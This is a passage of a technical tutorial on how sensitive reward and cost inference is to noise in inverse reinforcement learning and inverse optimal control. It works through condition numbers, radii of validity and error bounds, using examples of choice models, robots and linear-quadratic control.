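After removing the unidentifiable directions, the analyst can calculate how strongly behaviour responds to changes along the remaining ones. Here $x$ denotes the unknown numbers in the objective, such as utilities or feature weights, and $y$ denotes the measurements of behaviour, such as choice probabilities. The calculation near a given objective has five steps.

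1. Differentiate the forward map to get the derivative matrix $J$.
2. Remove the unidentifiable directions. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span all the other directions, make them the columns of a matrix $N$, and replace $J$ with $JN$.
3. Compute the singular values of $JN$. If one of them is zero, step 2 missed a direction.
4. Weight by the noise. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the observation noise, compute the singular values of $\Sigma^{-1/2}JN$ as well. These measure changes in behaviour in standard deviations of the noise.
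5. Read off three numbers from the largest and smallest singular values:

$$\text{amplification factor}=\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}},\qquad \text{condition number}=\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}},\qquad \text{relative condition number}=\frac{\|y\|}{\|x\|}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

The bars denote Euclidean length, and $x$ has no component left in the unidentifiable directions.

The amplification factor and the condition number are defined as in the driver example. The *relative condition number* is the largest percentage change in the inferred objective per one per cent change in the behaviour. For a linear map such as the driver's, the relative condition number cannot exceed the condition number, because $\|y\|$ is at most $\sigma_{\max}\|x\|$. Most behavioural models are nonlinear, and for these a small condition number puts no limit on the relative condition number.

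### Three options

Suppose an agent chooses once among three options by the exponential rule with $\alpha=1$. Let $p$ be the column of its three choice probabilities. Raising the utility of option $i$ raises $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers each other probability $p_j$ at the rate $p_ip_j$, so the derivative is

$$J=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$$

where $\operatorname{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding a constant to all three utilities changes nothing, so step 2 keeps only the changes that sum to zero.

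If the agent picks each option a third of the time, $J$ shrinks every such change to a third of its length. Both singular values are 1/3, which gives an amplification factor of 3 and a condition number of 1. If the probabilities are instead 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the derivative is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0.0196&-0.0098&-0.0098\\-0.0098&0.0099&-0.0001\\-0.0098&-0.0001&0.0099\end{pmatrix}$$

and the singular values are 0.0294 and 0.01. The larger belongs to the contrast between the popular option and the two rare ones, and the smaller to the contrast between the rare ones.

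| Choice probabilities | Amplification factor | Condition number | Relative condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.03 | 1.02 | 72 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 100 | 2.94 | 26 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the sensitivity to error rises 33-fold, but the condition number rises only from 1 to 2.94, which most analysts would consider harmless. The condition number stays low because both singular values shrink. They shrink because the agent nearly always picks the same option, so its choices provide little information about any of the utilities. If a logging error moves 0.001 of the probability from one rare option to the other, the inferred gap in utility between them changes by 0.2. The same error changes the gap by 0.006 when the options are equally likely.

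The relative condition number is misleading at the other end of the table, where the agent is nearly indifferent. An indifferent agent's utilities are equal, so they are all zero once the constant is removed, and any relative error is infinite. At (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), a 1 per cent error in the behaviour can change the inferred utilities by 72 per cent, but the absolute change is less than 0.02. The 72 per cent matters for finding out whether the agent has any preference at all, but not for ruling out a strong preference.

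The analyst needs the amplification factor to predict drift. The condition number then shows whether the weakness is general or confined to particular comparisons. In the driver example, where the condition number is 100, more evidence about the balance between speed and safety would help a great deal. In the bottom row of the table, almost every comparison needs more evidence. Reporting the weakest direction along with the numbers is useful because readers can act on a finding such as "the utilities of the two rare options are hard to tell apart".

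As in the two-room example, these figures depend on the normalisation. In the bottom row, the amplification factor is 100 if the utilities must sum to zero or if the popular option's utility is fixed at zero. It rises to 159 if a rare option's utility is fixed instead, because any error about that option then spreads to the other two.

Amplification factors also depend on $\alpha$. For general $\alpha$, the derivative is $(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top)/\alpha$, so at equal probabilities the amplification factor is $3\alpha$, while the condition number is still 1. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets $\alpha$, there called the temperature, to 1 because choices do not identify it separately from the scale of the reward. An analyst who does the same measures utility in units of $\alpha$ and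 should report drift in those units.

### Noise is rarely the same in every direction

The plain amplification factor allows for errors in the worst direction, but whether errors point that way depends on their source. Suppose both measurements of the driver come from one badly calibrated sensor, so their errors rise and fall together. The typical error might be 0.01 in the direction where both measurements increase equally and only 0.0001 in the direction where one increases and the other decreases. The sum of the weights then drifts by about $0.01/1=0.01$ and the difference by about $0.0001/0.01=0.01$. After step 4 both singular values are 100, so the weighted condition number is 1. If the two errors were independent and each of size 0.01, the difference would drift by about 1.

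Sampling noise also has a helpful shape. If the analyst records $n$ independent choices among the three options, the covariance matrix of the recorded frequencies is $(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top)/n$. With $\alpha=1$ this is the derivative matrix divided by $n$, so the directions in which behaviour responds weakly are also the ones in which it fluctuates least. (The frequencies always add up to 1, so $\Sigma$ has a zero of its own. The analyst can drop one frequency or use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only where it is not zero.) To first order, the covariance of the inferred utilities is the pseudo-inverse of $J$ divided by $n$, and the standard deviation in the weakest direction is

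$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{amplification factor}}{n}}$$

For 1,000 recorded choices, this is 0.055 at equal probabilities and 0.32 at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), an increase by a factor of 5.8, the square root of 33. The full factor of 33 applies to errors whose size does not depend on how often the agent picks an option, such as a fixed rate of mislabelled entries. An analyst who knows that the record contains errors but not how they arose should use the factor of 33.

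### Changing the units changes the answer

A delivery robot chooses among four routes, one for each combination of travel time (10 or 12 minutes) and road crossings (1 or 3). Its utility is a weighted sum of minutes and crossings. Suppose both weights are close to zero, so that the robot takes each route a quarter of the time, and let $\alpha=1$. The singular values are then both 0.5, the condition number is 1 and the amplification factor is 2.

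The condition number depends on how the analyst measures time and behaviour, even when the robot, the routes and the record stay the same. Recording time in seconds instead of minutes multiplies the time feature, and so one column of the derivative, by 60. The singular values become 30 and 0.5 and the condition number becomes 60, but the amplification factor is still 2. If the analyst uses hours, the condition number is again 60, but the amplification factor is 120. If the analyst uses seconds and measures behaviour by the average time and the average number of crossings, instead of by choice probabilities, the factor of 60 enters the calculation twice and the condition number is 3,600.

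The size of a condition number therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the units of the features. The analyst can put the features on a common scale by dividing each one by its standard deviation across the options. If the analyst has a specific question, it is better to choose units in which a change of 1 in any weight would affect the answer about equally. Statements about a single weight do not have this problem, because an uncertainty of 0.06 per minute is the same as an uncertainty of 0.001 per second.

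The analyst often needs only one quantity that depends on the weights. For a weighted sum $c^\top x$, the largest change per unit of error is the length of $c^\top J^+$, where $J^+$ is the pseudo-inverse, and this can be far smaller than the amplification factor implies. In the driver example, it is 1.4 for the sum of the two weights and 141 for their difference. Van der Laan and colleagues use the same idea for sequential choice. They prove that the difference in value between two policies in the same environment is the same for every reward that fits the behaviour, so an analyst can compute it with $\log\pi$ in place of the reward. An analyst who only wants to compare policies therefore doesn't need to choose a normalisation and can compute the sensitivity of that comparison directly.

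### Choices over time

In sequential problems, an analyst could differentiate every action probability in every state. For soft-optimal agents with linear rewards, summarising behaviour by the expected feature totals is simpler. The derivative of these totals is the matrix $H(\theta)$ introduced earlier, and its nonzero singular values give the amplification factor. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive a formula for the whole matrix.

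Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the feature totals along a path $\tau$, and let $F(\theta)$ be the best achievable total of expected reward and entropy bonus. If the weights $\theta$ change slightly in the direction $\xi$, the agent will adjust its policy, but this adjustment has no first-order effect on $F$ because the policy was already optimal. To first order, $F$ changes only because the old policy now earns a different reward. The derivative of $F$ is therefore the vector of expected feature totals, $\mathbb{E}[\phi(\tau)]$.

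Differentiating again means asking how these expected totals shift. The probability of a path is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on $\theta$. Since $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equals $(Q_{\text{soft}}-V)/\alpha$, it changes at the rate $A_t(\xi)/\alpha$, where $A_t(\xi)$ is again the advantage of the action at step $t$, measured in the extra reward $\xi\cdot\phi$. The expected totals therefore change at the rate

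$$\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi(\tau)\sum_tA_t(\xi)\Big]$$

The totals along any path split into three parts: their average, the sum of the advantages of the actions taken, and luck, meaning the effect of random transitions and a random starting state. The average contributes nothing because advantages have mean zero. Luck contributes nothing because it is uncorrelated with them. Advantages at different steps are uncorrelated with one another too, which leaves

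$$H(\theta)=\frac1\alpha\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[A_tA_t^\top\big]$$

where $A_t$ is the vector of advantages, one for each feature. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, there is no luck. The advantages along a path then add up to the difference between its feature totals and their average, and the formula becomes

$$H(\theta)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}[\phi(\tau)]}{\alpha}$$

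In this case the agent in effect chooses once among whole paths, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)/\alpha)$. The calculation is the same as for the three options, with paths replacing the options.

The first robot shows how this works. It can sweep the hallway for a reward of 1, or walk to the workshop and do one of two jobs there, the repair for 2 or another job for 1. Drop the discount and set $\alpha=1$. The robot sweeps with probability 0.21, repairs with probability 0.58 and does the other job with probability 0.21. If the rewards for sweeping and repairing are unknown, the features are the number of sweeps and the number of repairs, and

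$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.167&-0.122\\-0.122&0.244\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 0.334 and 0.078, so the condition number is 4.3 and the amplification factor is 12.9. In the weakest direction, both unknown rewards rise together. Only comparison with the other job can reveal this change, and the robot does that job in about one shift in five.

When the dynamics are random, the covariance of the feature totals overstates how much can be learned from the behaviour. Suppose one of the features is the number of rainy days during a robot's deliveries. Its variance is well above zero because the weather differs from record to record. But the robot's actions don't affect the rain, so all the advantages for this feature are zero, and the behaviour can't show how the robot's objective weighs rain. The formula with advantages correctly gives zero for this feature, which the covariance would hide.

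For the noise weighting, let $G$ be the covariance matrix of the feature totals. If the analyst finds the weights whose expected totals match the averages in $n$ recorded paths, then for large $n$ the inferred weights have covariance $H^{-1}GH^{-1}/n$, a standard result that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour apply to this problem. With deterministic dynamics, a fixed start and a correct model, $G=\alpha H$, so the covariance simplifies to $\alpha H^{-1}/n$. After 1,000 shifts, the estimates of the robot's two rewards would have a standard deviation of 0.11 in their weakest direction.

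Random dynamics add chance variation to $G$ but not to $H$, so matching totals becomes less precise. Maximum likelihood looks for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable, given the states in which the agent took them. It should avoid this loss of precision but may be hard to compute. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-state example in which a reward halfway between two others fits the data worse than either, so a search that accepts only improvements in fit may stop at the wrong answer.

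### Linear-quadratic control

Control engineers study the inverse problem mostly in a setting where the state moves linearly and the cost is quadratic. The state $s(t)$ is a vector, for example a position and a velocity, and the control $u(t)$ might be a force. The agent chooses the control to minimise

$$\int_0^T\big(s^\top Qs+u^\top Ru\big)\,dt+s(T)^\top Q_Ts(T)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \dot s=Ms+Bu$$

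The matrix $Q$ penalises distance from the target, $R$ penalises effort, and $Q_T$ penalises the distance remaining at the end. The best control is always a linear response to the state, $u=-K(t)s$, so the *gain* $K(t)$ fully describes the behaviour. The forward map takes the cost matrices to the gain. Although the agent is exactly optimal, its controls are continuous, so the gain changes smoothly with the cost and the forward map has a derivative.

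In the simplest case, the state is a single number, $\dot s=u$, the cost is $qs^2+u^2$ and the horizon is very long. The gain is then $\sqrt q$, and its derivative is $1/(2\sqrt q)$. The amplification factor is $2\sqrt q$, so an error of 0.01 in the gain changes the inferred $q$ by 0.02 if $q=1$ and by 0.2 if $q=100$. The relative condition number is 2 for every $q$, and the condition number is always 1 because there is only one unknown.

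Larger problems have unidentifiable directions again. Multiplying all the cost matrices by the same number leaves an exactly optimal agent's gain unchanged. Others come from a form of potential shaping, which *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) describes for systems with fewer controls than state variables. For any symmetric matrix $S$ with $SB=0$, adding $M^\top S+SM$ to $Q$ and subtracting $S$ from $Q_T$ changes the total cost by $-s(0)^\top Ss(0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts.

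Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, avoid differentiating the forward map and work from the conditions for optimality. One of their examples has discrete time steps, two state variables, one control and the cost $\omega_1s_1^2+\omega_2s_2^2+\omega_3u^2$ at each step. A small extra push on the control changes the state by (1, 3) times the push at once, and by (2, 3) times the push one step later. If the control was optimal, the push cannot change the total cost to first order, so

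$$2s_1\omega_1+6s_2\omega_2+2u\,\omega_3+2\lambda_1+3\lambda_2=0$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the effects of the next state on all the cost still to come. The analyst observes $s_1$, $s_2$ and $u$, which leaves five unknowns. Each further observation adds an equation. Jin and colleagues rewrite the earlier equations every time so that $\lambda$ always refers to the first state after the record ends, and the number of unknowns stays at five. The coefficients of all these equations form the *recovery matrix*.

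The true weights solve every equation, and so does any multiple of them. The analyst can therefore recover the weights up to scale from four independent equations, which take at least four observations. Further observations add little once the system has settled at its target, because $s_1$, $s_2$ and $u$ are then all close to zero and the weights almost drop out of the equation. If two sets of weights that are not multiples of each other explain the trajectory equally well, even a very long record will not provide a fourth independent equation. If the analyst has left out a feature that the agent cares about, the record will probably provide a fifth independent equation, and then no weights fit.

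A zero singular value means the opposite here of what it means in $J$. The recovery matrix should have exactly one zero singular value, because the solution lies in that direction. Sensitivity depends on the second-smallest singular value, $\sigma_2$. If $\sigma_2$ is also tiny, very different weights nearly satisfy all the equations. To first order, an error $E$ in the matrix moves a solution $v$ by at most $\|Ev\|/\sigma_2$. Noise also lifts the smallest singular value above zero, so Jin and colleagues divide $\sigma_2$ by the smallest singular value and stop collecting data when this ratio passes a threshold. They call the ratio $\kappa$, the symbol many textbooks use for the condition number, but here a large value is desirable.

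Yu and Ni treat a harder problem, in which the analyst does not know $M$ and $B$ either. The analyst can recover the gain $K(t)$ and the combined dynamics $M-BK(t)$ from the observed states and controls. If the gain were constant, many pairs of $M$ and $B$ would give the same combination. With a finite horizon, however, the gain usually changes as the end approaches, and if it varies enough, the analyst can separate $M$ from $B$. Yu and Ni use three indices to measure this variation, the variety of the recorded states, and the sensitivity of the cost. They remove the scale by requiring the diagonal entries of $R$ to add up to the number of controls, and the shaping by assuming that $Q_T$ is a known multiple of $Q$.

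The index for the cost considers every change $(\Delta Q,\Delta R)$ of length 1 that respects these two restrictions. Let $P_\Delta(t)$ be the matrix of extra future cost that the change would cause if the agent kept its present policy. The *cost index* is

$$c=\min_{(\Delta Q,\,\Delta R)}\left(\int_0^T\big\|B^\top P_\Delta(t)-\Delta R\,K(t)\big\|^2dt\right)^{1/2}$$

Yu and Ni introduce the expression between the bars as the amount by which a condition for optimality fails. Differentiating $RK=B^\top P$, where $P$ is the matrix of future cost under the optimal policy, shows that the expression is also $R$ times the first-order change in the optimal gain. The cost index is therefore the smallest singular value of the forward map's derivative, restricted to the permitted changes and with the gain weighted by $R$. Yu and Ni prove that a positive index is enough to identify the cost once $M$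 and $B$ are known, and is also necessary if $Q$ penalises every direction of the state. They then use the index to derive an error bound.

For the one-dimensional system with $q=1$ and no terminal cost, the index is 1.6 for a horizon of 10 and 0.018 for a horizon of 0.1. Part of the difference is that the longer record contains more data. But the average response per unit of time is also about nine times weaker over the short horizon, because an agent with so little time left steers very little, regardless of how much it penalizes being off target.

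### Derivatives estimated from data

In practice, analysts approximate the derivative $J$ by computing it at an inferred objective, with estimated dynamics, or by simulating an agent under slightly different rewards. The matrix they get is $J+E$ for some unknown error $E$. By Weyl's inequality, each singular value of $J+E$ differs from the corresponding singular value of $J$ by at most the largest singular value of $E$. This bound is the same for every singular value, so an error that is negligible relative to the large ones can still exceed the small ones.

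For the agent with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the true singular values are 0.0294, 0.01 and, for the constant, 0. If the error has size 0.01, the analyst may find anything from 0.019 to 0.039 for the largest, from 0 to 0.02 for the middle one and from 0 to 0.01 for the smallest, so a computed value of 0.008 could belong to a direction that behaviour reveals weakly or to one that it does not reveal at all. Since singular values are never negative, noise can only raise a zero, so an unidentifiable direction tends to look like one that could be estimated with more data.

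Errors of this size are easy to make. To estimate the derivative by simulation, an analyst might run the agent 10,000 times, raise one utility by 0.1, run it another 10,000 times and divide the change in the frequencies by 0.1. For an option with probability 0.01, the standard error is about 0.014, which is larger than the singular value the analyst is trying to measure. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about two million runs before the change and two million after. When the behavioural model supplies a formula for the derivative, as in all the examples above, using the formula is much better. With the three options, inserting slightly wrong probabilities into $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ still gives exactly zero for the constant.

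The same difficulty appears in an early use of condition numbers in this field. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, infer an agent's reward weights while it is still learning. They assume that each update to its policy follows the gradient of its expected reward. The update is then a known matrix times the weights, and the analyst can find the weights by least squares. But the analyst has to estimate the matrix from recorded trajectories. To bound the resulting error, Ramponi and colleagues use a classical result whose main term is the condition number divided by the largest singular value, which is just the amplification factor. When the matrix leaves no direction unidentified and its error is the only one, their bound on the relative error in the weights simplifies to

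$$\frac{\|E\|}{\sigma_{\min}-\|E\|}$$

where $\|E\|$ is the largest singular value of the error. The bound requires $\|E\|$ to be smaller than $\sigma_{\min}$. If it is half as large, the inferred weights may already be wrong by 100 per cent.

An analyst who has to estimate the derivative should therefore also estimate its error, for example by repeating the calculation on resampled data. It is also safer to find the unidentifiable directions from theory than from small computed singular values. For the remaining directions, it is more honest to report the amplification factor as a range than as a single figure. If the smallest computed singular value is 0.03 and the error is at most 0.01, the factor lies between 25 and 50. If the computed value is 0.008 with the same error bound, the factor is at least 56 and may be infinite.

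## Check whether the noise is small enough for the bound to hold

Because the forward map is curved, the amplification factor and the condition number are exact only for infinitely small errors. For errors of realistic size, the true drift can be several times larger than they predict, or infinite.

### A choice made 99 times in 100

An agent chooses once between two options by the exponential rule with $\alpha=1$. Fix the utility of the worse option at zero, so that the only unknown is the utility of the better one, $u$. If the agent picks the better option with probability $p$, then

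$$u=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $p=0.99$ this gives $u=4.595$. The probability changes at the rate $p(1-p)=0.0099$ as $u$ changes, so the amplification factor is 101. With a single unknown, the condition number is again 1.

| Recorded probability | Error | First-order drift | True drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.980 | −0.010 | −1.01 | −0.703 |
| 0.985 | −0.005 | −0.505 | −0.411 |
| 0.991 | +0.001 | +0.101 | +0.106 |
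| 0.995 | +0.005 | +0.505 | +0.698 |
| 0.999 | +0.009 | +0.909 | +2.31 |
| 1.000 | +0.010 | +1.01 | infinite |

For an error of 0.001, the first-order figure is good enough for most purposes. For an error of 0.005, it is too low by more than a quarter if the error is upward and too high by about a quarter if the error is downward, because the inverse gets steeper as $p$ approaches 1. Its slope is 68 at 0.985, 101 at 0.99 and 201 at 0.995. An upward error of 0.01 leaves no contrary choices in the record, so the inferred utility is infinite.

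Errors of this size are common. In 100 recorded choices the analyst should expect one contrary choice, but there is a 37 per cent chance ($0.99^{100}$) of seeing none, in which case the estimated utility is infinite. The usual first-order formula does not reflect this risk and gives the estimate a standard deviation of only 1.0. The analyst needs 459 choices to bring the chance of an infinite estimate below 1 per cent.

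An analyst therefore needs both an amplification factor and a *radius of validity*, the largest noise size at which a bound computed from the local inverse is guaranteed to hold.

### Distance to the nearest ill-posed problem

The amplification factor gives a rough idea of the distance to the breakdown. In the two-option example, the inverse breaks down when the recorded probability reaches 1, at a distance of $1-p$. Multiplying this distance by the amplification factor, $1/(p(1-p))$, gives $1/p$, which lies between 1 and 2 whenever $p$ is at least one half. So if the amplification factor is 101, an error somewhere between 1/101 and 2/101 will produce an infinite estimate.

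For matrices the relation is exact. The smallest change that makes an invertible matrix singular has size $\sigma_{\min}$, where the size of a matrix is its largest singular value. By Weyl's inequality, no smaller change is enough, and removing the matrix's weakest direction is a change of exactly this size. Dividing by the size of the original matrix gives $\sigma_{\min}/\sigma_{\max}$, which is one divided by the condition number. The driver's matrix had entries of 0.505 and 0.495 and a condition number of 100. Changing each entry by 0.005 makes all four equal to 0.5, and then the measurements depend only on the sum of the two weights. An analyst who knows the entries only to within 0.005 therefore cannot tell whether the driver's behaviour distinguishes speed from safety.

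James Demmel showed in 1987 that for many other problems in numerical analysis, such as finding the eigenvalues of a matrix or the roots of a polynomial, a larger condition number also means that the nearest ill-posed problem is closer.

The inverse fails completely at this distance, but the first-order estimate becomes inaccurate well before that. In the table, an error of 0.009 is still below the breakdown point of 0.01, but the true drift is already two and a half times the first-order estimate.

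### A bound for soft-optimal agents

Bounding the drift at finite noise requires knowing how quickly the derivative of the forward map can change. The Newton–Kantorovich theorem gives a bound for any smooth map with as many measurements as unknowns. If the derivative matrix changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the objective, the drift is at most twice the first-order estimate for noise up to $\sigma_{\min}^2/(2L)$. In the two-option example $L$ is 0.096, so the bound holds only for noise up to 0.0005. Because this limit depends on the square of the smallest singular value, it is very strict when the behaviour is only weakly informative.

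Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain a much less strict limit for soft-optimal agents with linear rewards. Their argument uses the matrix $H(\theta)$, the derivative of the expected feature totals with respect to the weights. As the behaviour becomes less informative, $H$ shrinks, but so does the rate at which $H$ changes.

To see why, let $Z_\xi$ be the sum of the advantages along a path, measured in the extra reward $\xi\cdot\phi$. The earlier formula for $H$ then becomes

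$$\xi^\top H(\theta)\,\xi=\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[Z_\xi^2\big]$$

If the weights move in another direction $\zeta$, this quantity changes at the rate

$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Z_\xi^2\,Z_\zeta\big]$$

Suppose the vector of summed advantages, which has one entry per feature, has length at most $b$ for every path and all weights. Then $Z_\zeta$ is at most $b\|\zeta\|$, so the rate of change of $\xi^\top H\xi$ is at most $b\|\zeta\|/\alpha$ times its value. This property is called pseudo-self-concordance. It means that moving the weights by a distance $\|\Delta\|$ can multiply or divide $\xi^\top H\xi$ by at most $e^S$, where $S=b\|\Delta\|/\alpha$.

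Now let $\varepsilon$ be the error in the recorded feature totals and $\Delta$ the drift it causes. The analyst chooses weights that reproduce the recorded totals, so the error equals the change in the expected totals between the true weights and the inferred ones:

$$\varepsilon=\int_0^1H(\theta+s\Delta)\,\Delta\,ds$$

Multiply both sides by $\Delta^\top$. Along the way $H$ can shrink by a factor of $e^{-sS}$ at most, which gives

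$$\Delta^\top\varepsilon\;\ge\;\Delta^\top H(\theta)\Delta\int_0^1e^{-sS}ds\;=\;\Delta^\top H(\theta)\Delta\;\frac{1-e^{-S}}{S}$$

Measure the drift by $\|\Delta\|_H=\sqrt{\Delta^\top H\Delta}$ and the error by $\|\varepsilon\|_{H^{-1}}=\sqrt{\varepsilon^\top H^{-1}\varepsilon}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\Delta^\top\varepsilon$ is at most the product of the two, so

$$\|\Delta\|_H\;\le\;\frac{S}{1-e^{-S}}\;\|\varepsilon\|_{H^{-1}}$$

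The first-order estimate of the drift is $H^{-1}\varepsilon$, and its length in the same measure is $\|\varepsilon\|_{H^{-1}}$. The fraction in front is therefore the largest factor by which curvature can make the drift exceed this estimate. It is close to 1 when $S$ is small, and at $S=1$ it is $1/(1-1/e)$, or about 1.58.

Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $H$, so that the amplification factor is $1/\lambda$. All weights with $\|\Delta\|_H\le\alpha\sqrt\lambda/b$ form an ellipsoid around the true ones, and everywhere inside it $S$ is at most 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the inferred weights stay inside the ellipsoid if $\|\varepsilon\|_{H^{-1}}$ is at most $1-1/e$, or 0.632, times $\alpha\sqrt\lambda/b$. In ordinary Euclidean lengths it is enough that

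$$\|\varepsilon\|\;\le\;0.632\,\frac{\alpha\lambda}{b}$$

and the drift is then at most $1.58\,\|\varepsilon\|/\lambda$. The right-hand side of the inequality is a radius of validity, and it shrinks in proportion to $\lambda$. If the amplification factor doubles, each unit of noise can do twice the damage and the bound tolerates only half as much noise.

In the two-option example, the only feature is whether the agent picks the better option. The advantage of picking the better option is $1-p$ and the advantage of picking the other is $-p$. Neither can exceed 1 in size, so $b=1$. The radius is $0.632\times0.0099=0.00626$, twelve times the radius the general-purpose theorem allows. An error of this size is guaranteed to produce a drift of at most 1, and an upward error of this size produces a drift of 0.989.

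The bound is so tight here because $p(1-p)$ decays almost exactly like $e^{-u}$ when $p$ is near 1, the fastest decay that pseudo-self-concordance allows. The bound is looser at $p=0.5$, where the radius is 0.158 and the guaranteed limit is again 1, but the true drift is only 0.65.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that for any weights inside the ellipsoid, the probability of every path is within a factor of $e$ of its true value. In the example, an error of 0.00626 lowers the probability of the contrary choice from 0.01 to 0.0037, a factor of 2.7. The first-order estimate is therefore accurate to within a factor of 1.58 as long as the error does not make the agent's rare choices look much rarer than they are.

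### How much noise for how much accuracy

A factor of 1.58 may be too coarse, or an analyst may have to accept noise outside the radius. An intermediate step in the same proof covers both cases. Let $r=b\|\varepsilon\|/(\alpha\lambda)$, which is the worst first-order drift in units of $\alpha/b$. If $r$ is less than 1, then

$$\|\Delta\|\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{b}\,\log\frac{1}{1-r}$$

For the two-option example this gives the following limits.

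| Error | First-order drift | Guaranteed limit | True drift, upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.703 | 0.698 |
| 0.00626 | 0.632 | 1.00 | 0.989 |
| 0.009 | 0.909 | 2.40 | 2.31 |
| 0.0099 | 1.00 | none | 4.62 |

The limit stays within 10 per cent of the first-order figure only if $r$ is at most about 0.18, which here means an error of at most 0.0017.

All of this requires a value for $b$. Suppose the feature totals from any step onwards are never longer than $B_\phi$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that $b=2B_\phi$ is then always safe under deterministic dynamics. If the dynamics are random, they can guarantee only $b=2TB_\phi$, where $T$ is the number of steps. In a task with 100 steps, this larger value makes the radius 100 times smaller. The larger value covers the case where every advantage along a path is as large as it can be and points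 the same way, which will rarely happen. It is therefore worth calculating $b$ for the specific task. Even in the two-option example, doing so doubles the radius, because the general formula gives $b=2$.

The earlier example of a robot that sweeps, repairs or does another job has two unknowns. The smallest eigenvalue of $H$ was 0.078. The feature totals for the three jobs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so no path can be further than $\sqrt2$ from the average, and $b=\sqrt2$. The radius is 0.035. The typical error in the two totals is 0.064 after 100 recorded shifts, which is larger than the radius, but falls to 0.020 after 1,000, which is small enough.

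For sampling noise, which is smallest in the weak directions, the test in Euclidean lengths is stricter than necessary. The robot's typical error falls within the permitted range after about 130 shifts when measured by $\|\varepsilon\|_{H^{-1}}$, compared with about 340 for the Euclidean test. The permitted error shrinks in proportion to $\lambda$, so averaging down noise of a fixed shape would take a number of records proportional to $1/\lambda^2$. For sampling noise from a correct model with deterministic dynamics, a number proportional to $1/\lambda$ is enough.

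Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this into an explicit sample size. For the two-option agent, their proof guarantees with 95 per cent probability that the inferred utility stays inside the ellipsoid once the record contains about 7,500 choices. An ordinary normal approximation suggests that about 1,000 would be enough. The proof needs more because its guarantee must hold for any distribution of feature totals with the same bounds.

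### Working from the inferred objective

The analyst can't compute $\lambda$ at the true weights because they are unknown. But the inequality above holds between any two sets of weights, so the analyst can centre the ellipsoid on the inferred weights and work out how far away the true ones could be. To do this, the analyst needs an upper limit on the size of the error.

Suppose this limit is 0.005 and the recorded probability is 0.985. Then $\lambda$ is 0.0148, the radius is 0.0093, and the noise passes the test, so the true utility is within 0.413 of the inferred one. If the true probability is 0.99, the actual distance is 0.411. If the recorded probability is 0.995, $\lambda$ is 0.0050 and the radius is 0.0031. The noise then fails the test, as it should, because the true probability could be 1.

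When the noise is too large for the first bound to hold, the analyst can use a second version, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove for weights of length at most $B_\theta$. It holds for any amount of noise, but the factor 1.58 becomes $S/(1-e^{-S})$, where $S=2bB_\theta/\alpha$. If the analyst of the two-option agent is sure that $u$ lies between −10 and 10, $S$ is 20 and so is the factor. For an error of 0.005, the bound is then 10.1, although the true drift is at most 0.7. The limit on the weights does prevent infinite estimates, because the analyst now infers $u=10$ from a record with no contrary choices.

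All these bounds limit the distance to the weights that would fit best with unlimited data. Those weights are the agent's own only if the behavioural model is right.

### A bound for linear-quadratic control

In linear-quadratic control, Yu and Ni bound the error in the inferred cost by comparing two matrices. If the vector $x$ contains the unknown entries of the cost matrices $Q$ and $R$, the optimality conditions at the recorded times are $Wx=0$, where $W$ depends on the agent's gain and the dynamics. The analyst has to estimate the gain and dynamics from noisy data, which gives a different matrix $\hat W$, and then chooses the permitted cost $\hat x$ that minimises $\|\hat W\hat x\|$. Let $m$ be the largest singular value of $\hat W - W$, and let $c$ be the cost index computed at the recorded times.

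The true cost $x$ is itself permitted, so $\|\hat W\hat x\|$ is no larger than $\|\hat Wx\|$. Since $Wx=0$, the latter equals $\|(\hat W-W)x\|$, which is at most $m\|x\|$. By the triangle inequality, $\|\hat W(\hat x-x)\|$ is then at most $2m\|x\|$. On the other hand, $W$ stretches every permitted change by at least $c$, so by Weyl's inequality $\hat W$ stretches it by at least $c-m$. Combining the two gives

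$$\frac{\|\hat x-x\|}{\|x\|}\;\le\;\frac{2m}{c-m}$$

provided that $m<c$. If $m$ is one hundredth of $c$, the inferred cost is within about 2 per cent of the true one. At one tenth the bound is 22 per cent, and at one third it has reached 100 per cent, which would be compatible with an inferred cost of zero. Once $m$ reaches $c$ the bound says nothing, and it can't, because a matrix error of that size can create an unidentifiable direction. The radius of validity is therefore the distance to the nearest ill-posed problem, but most of the range inside it gives bounds too weak to use. For an error of at most 10 per cent, $m$ has to be below $c/21$.

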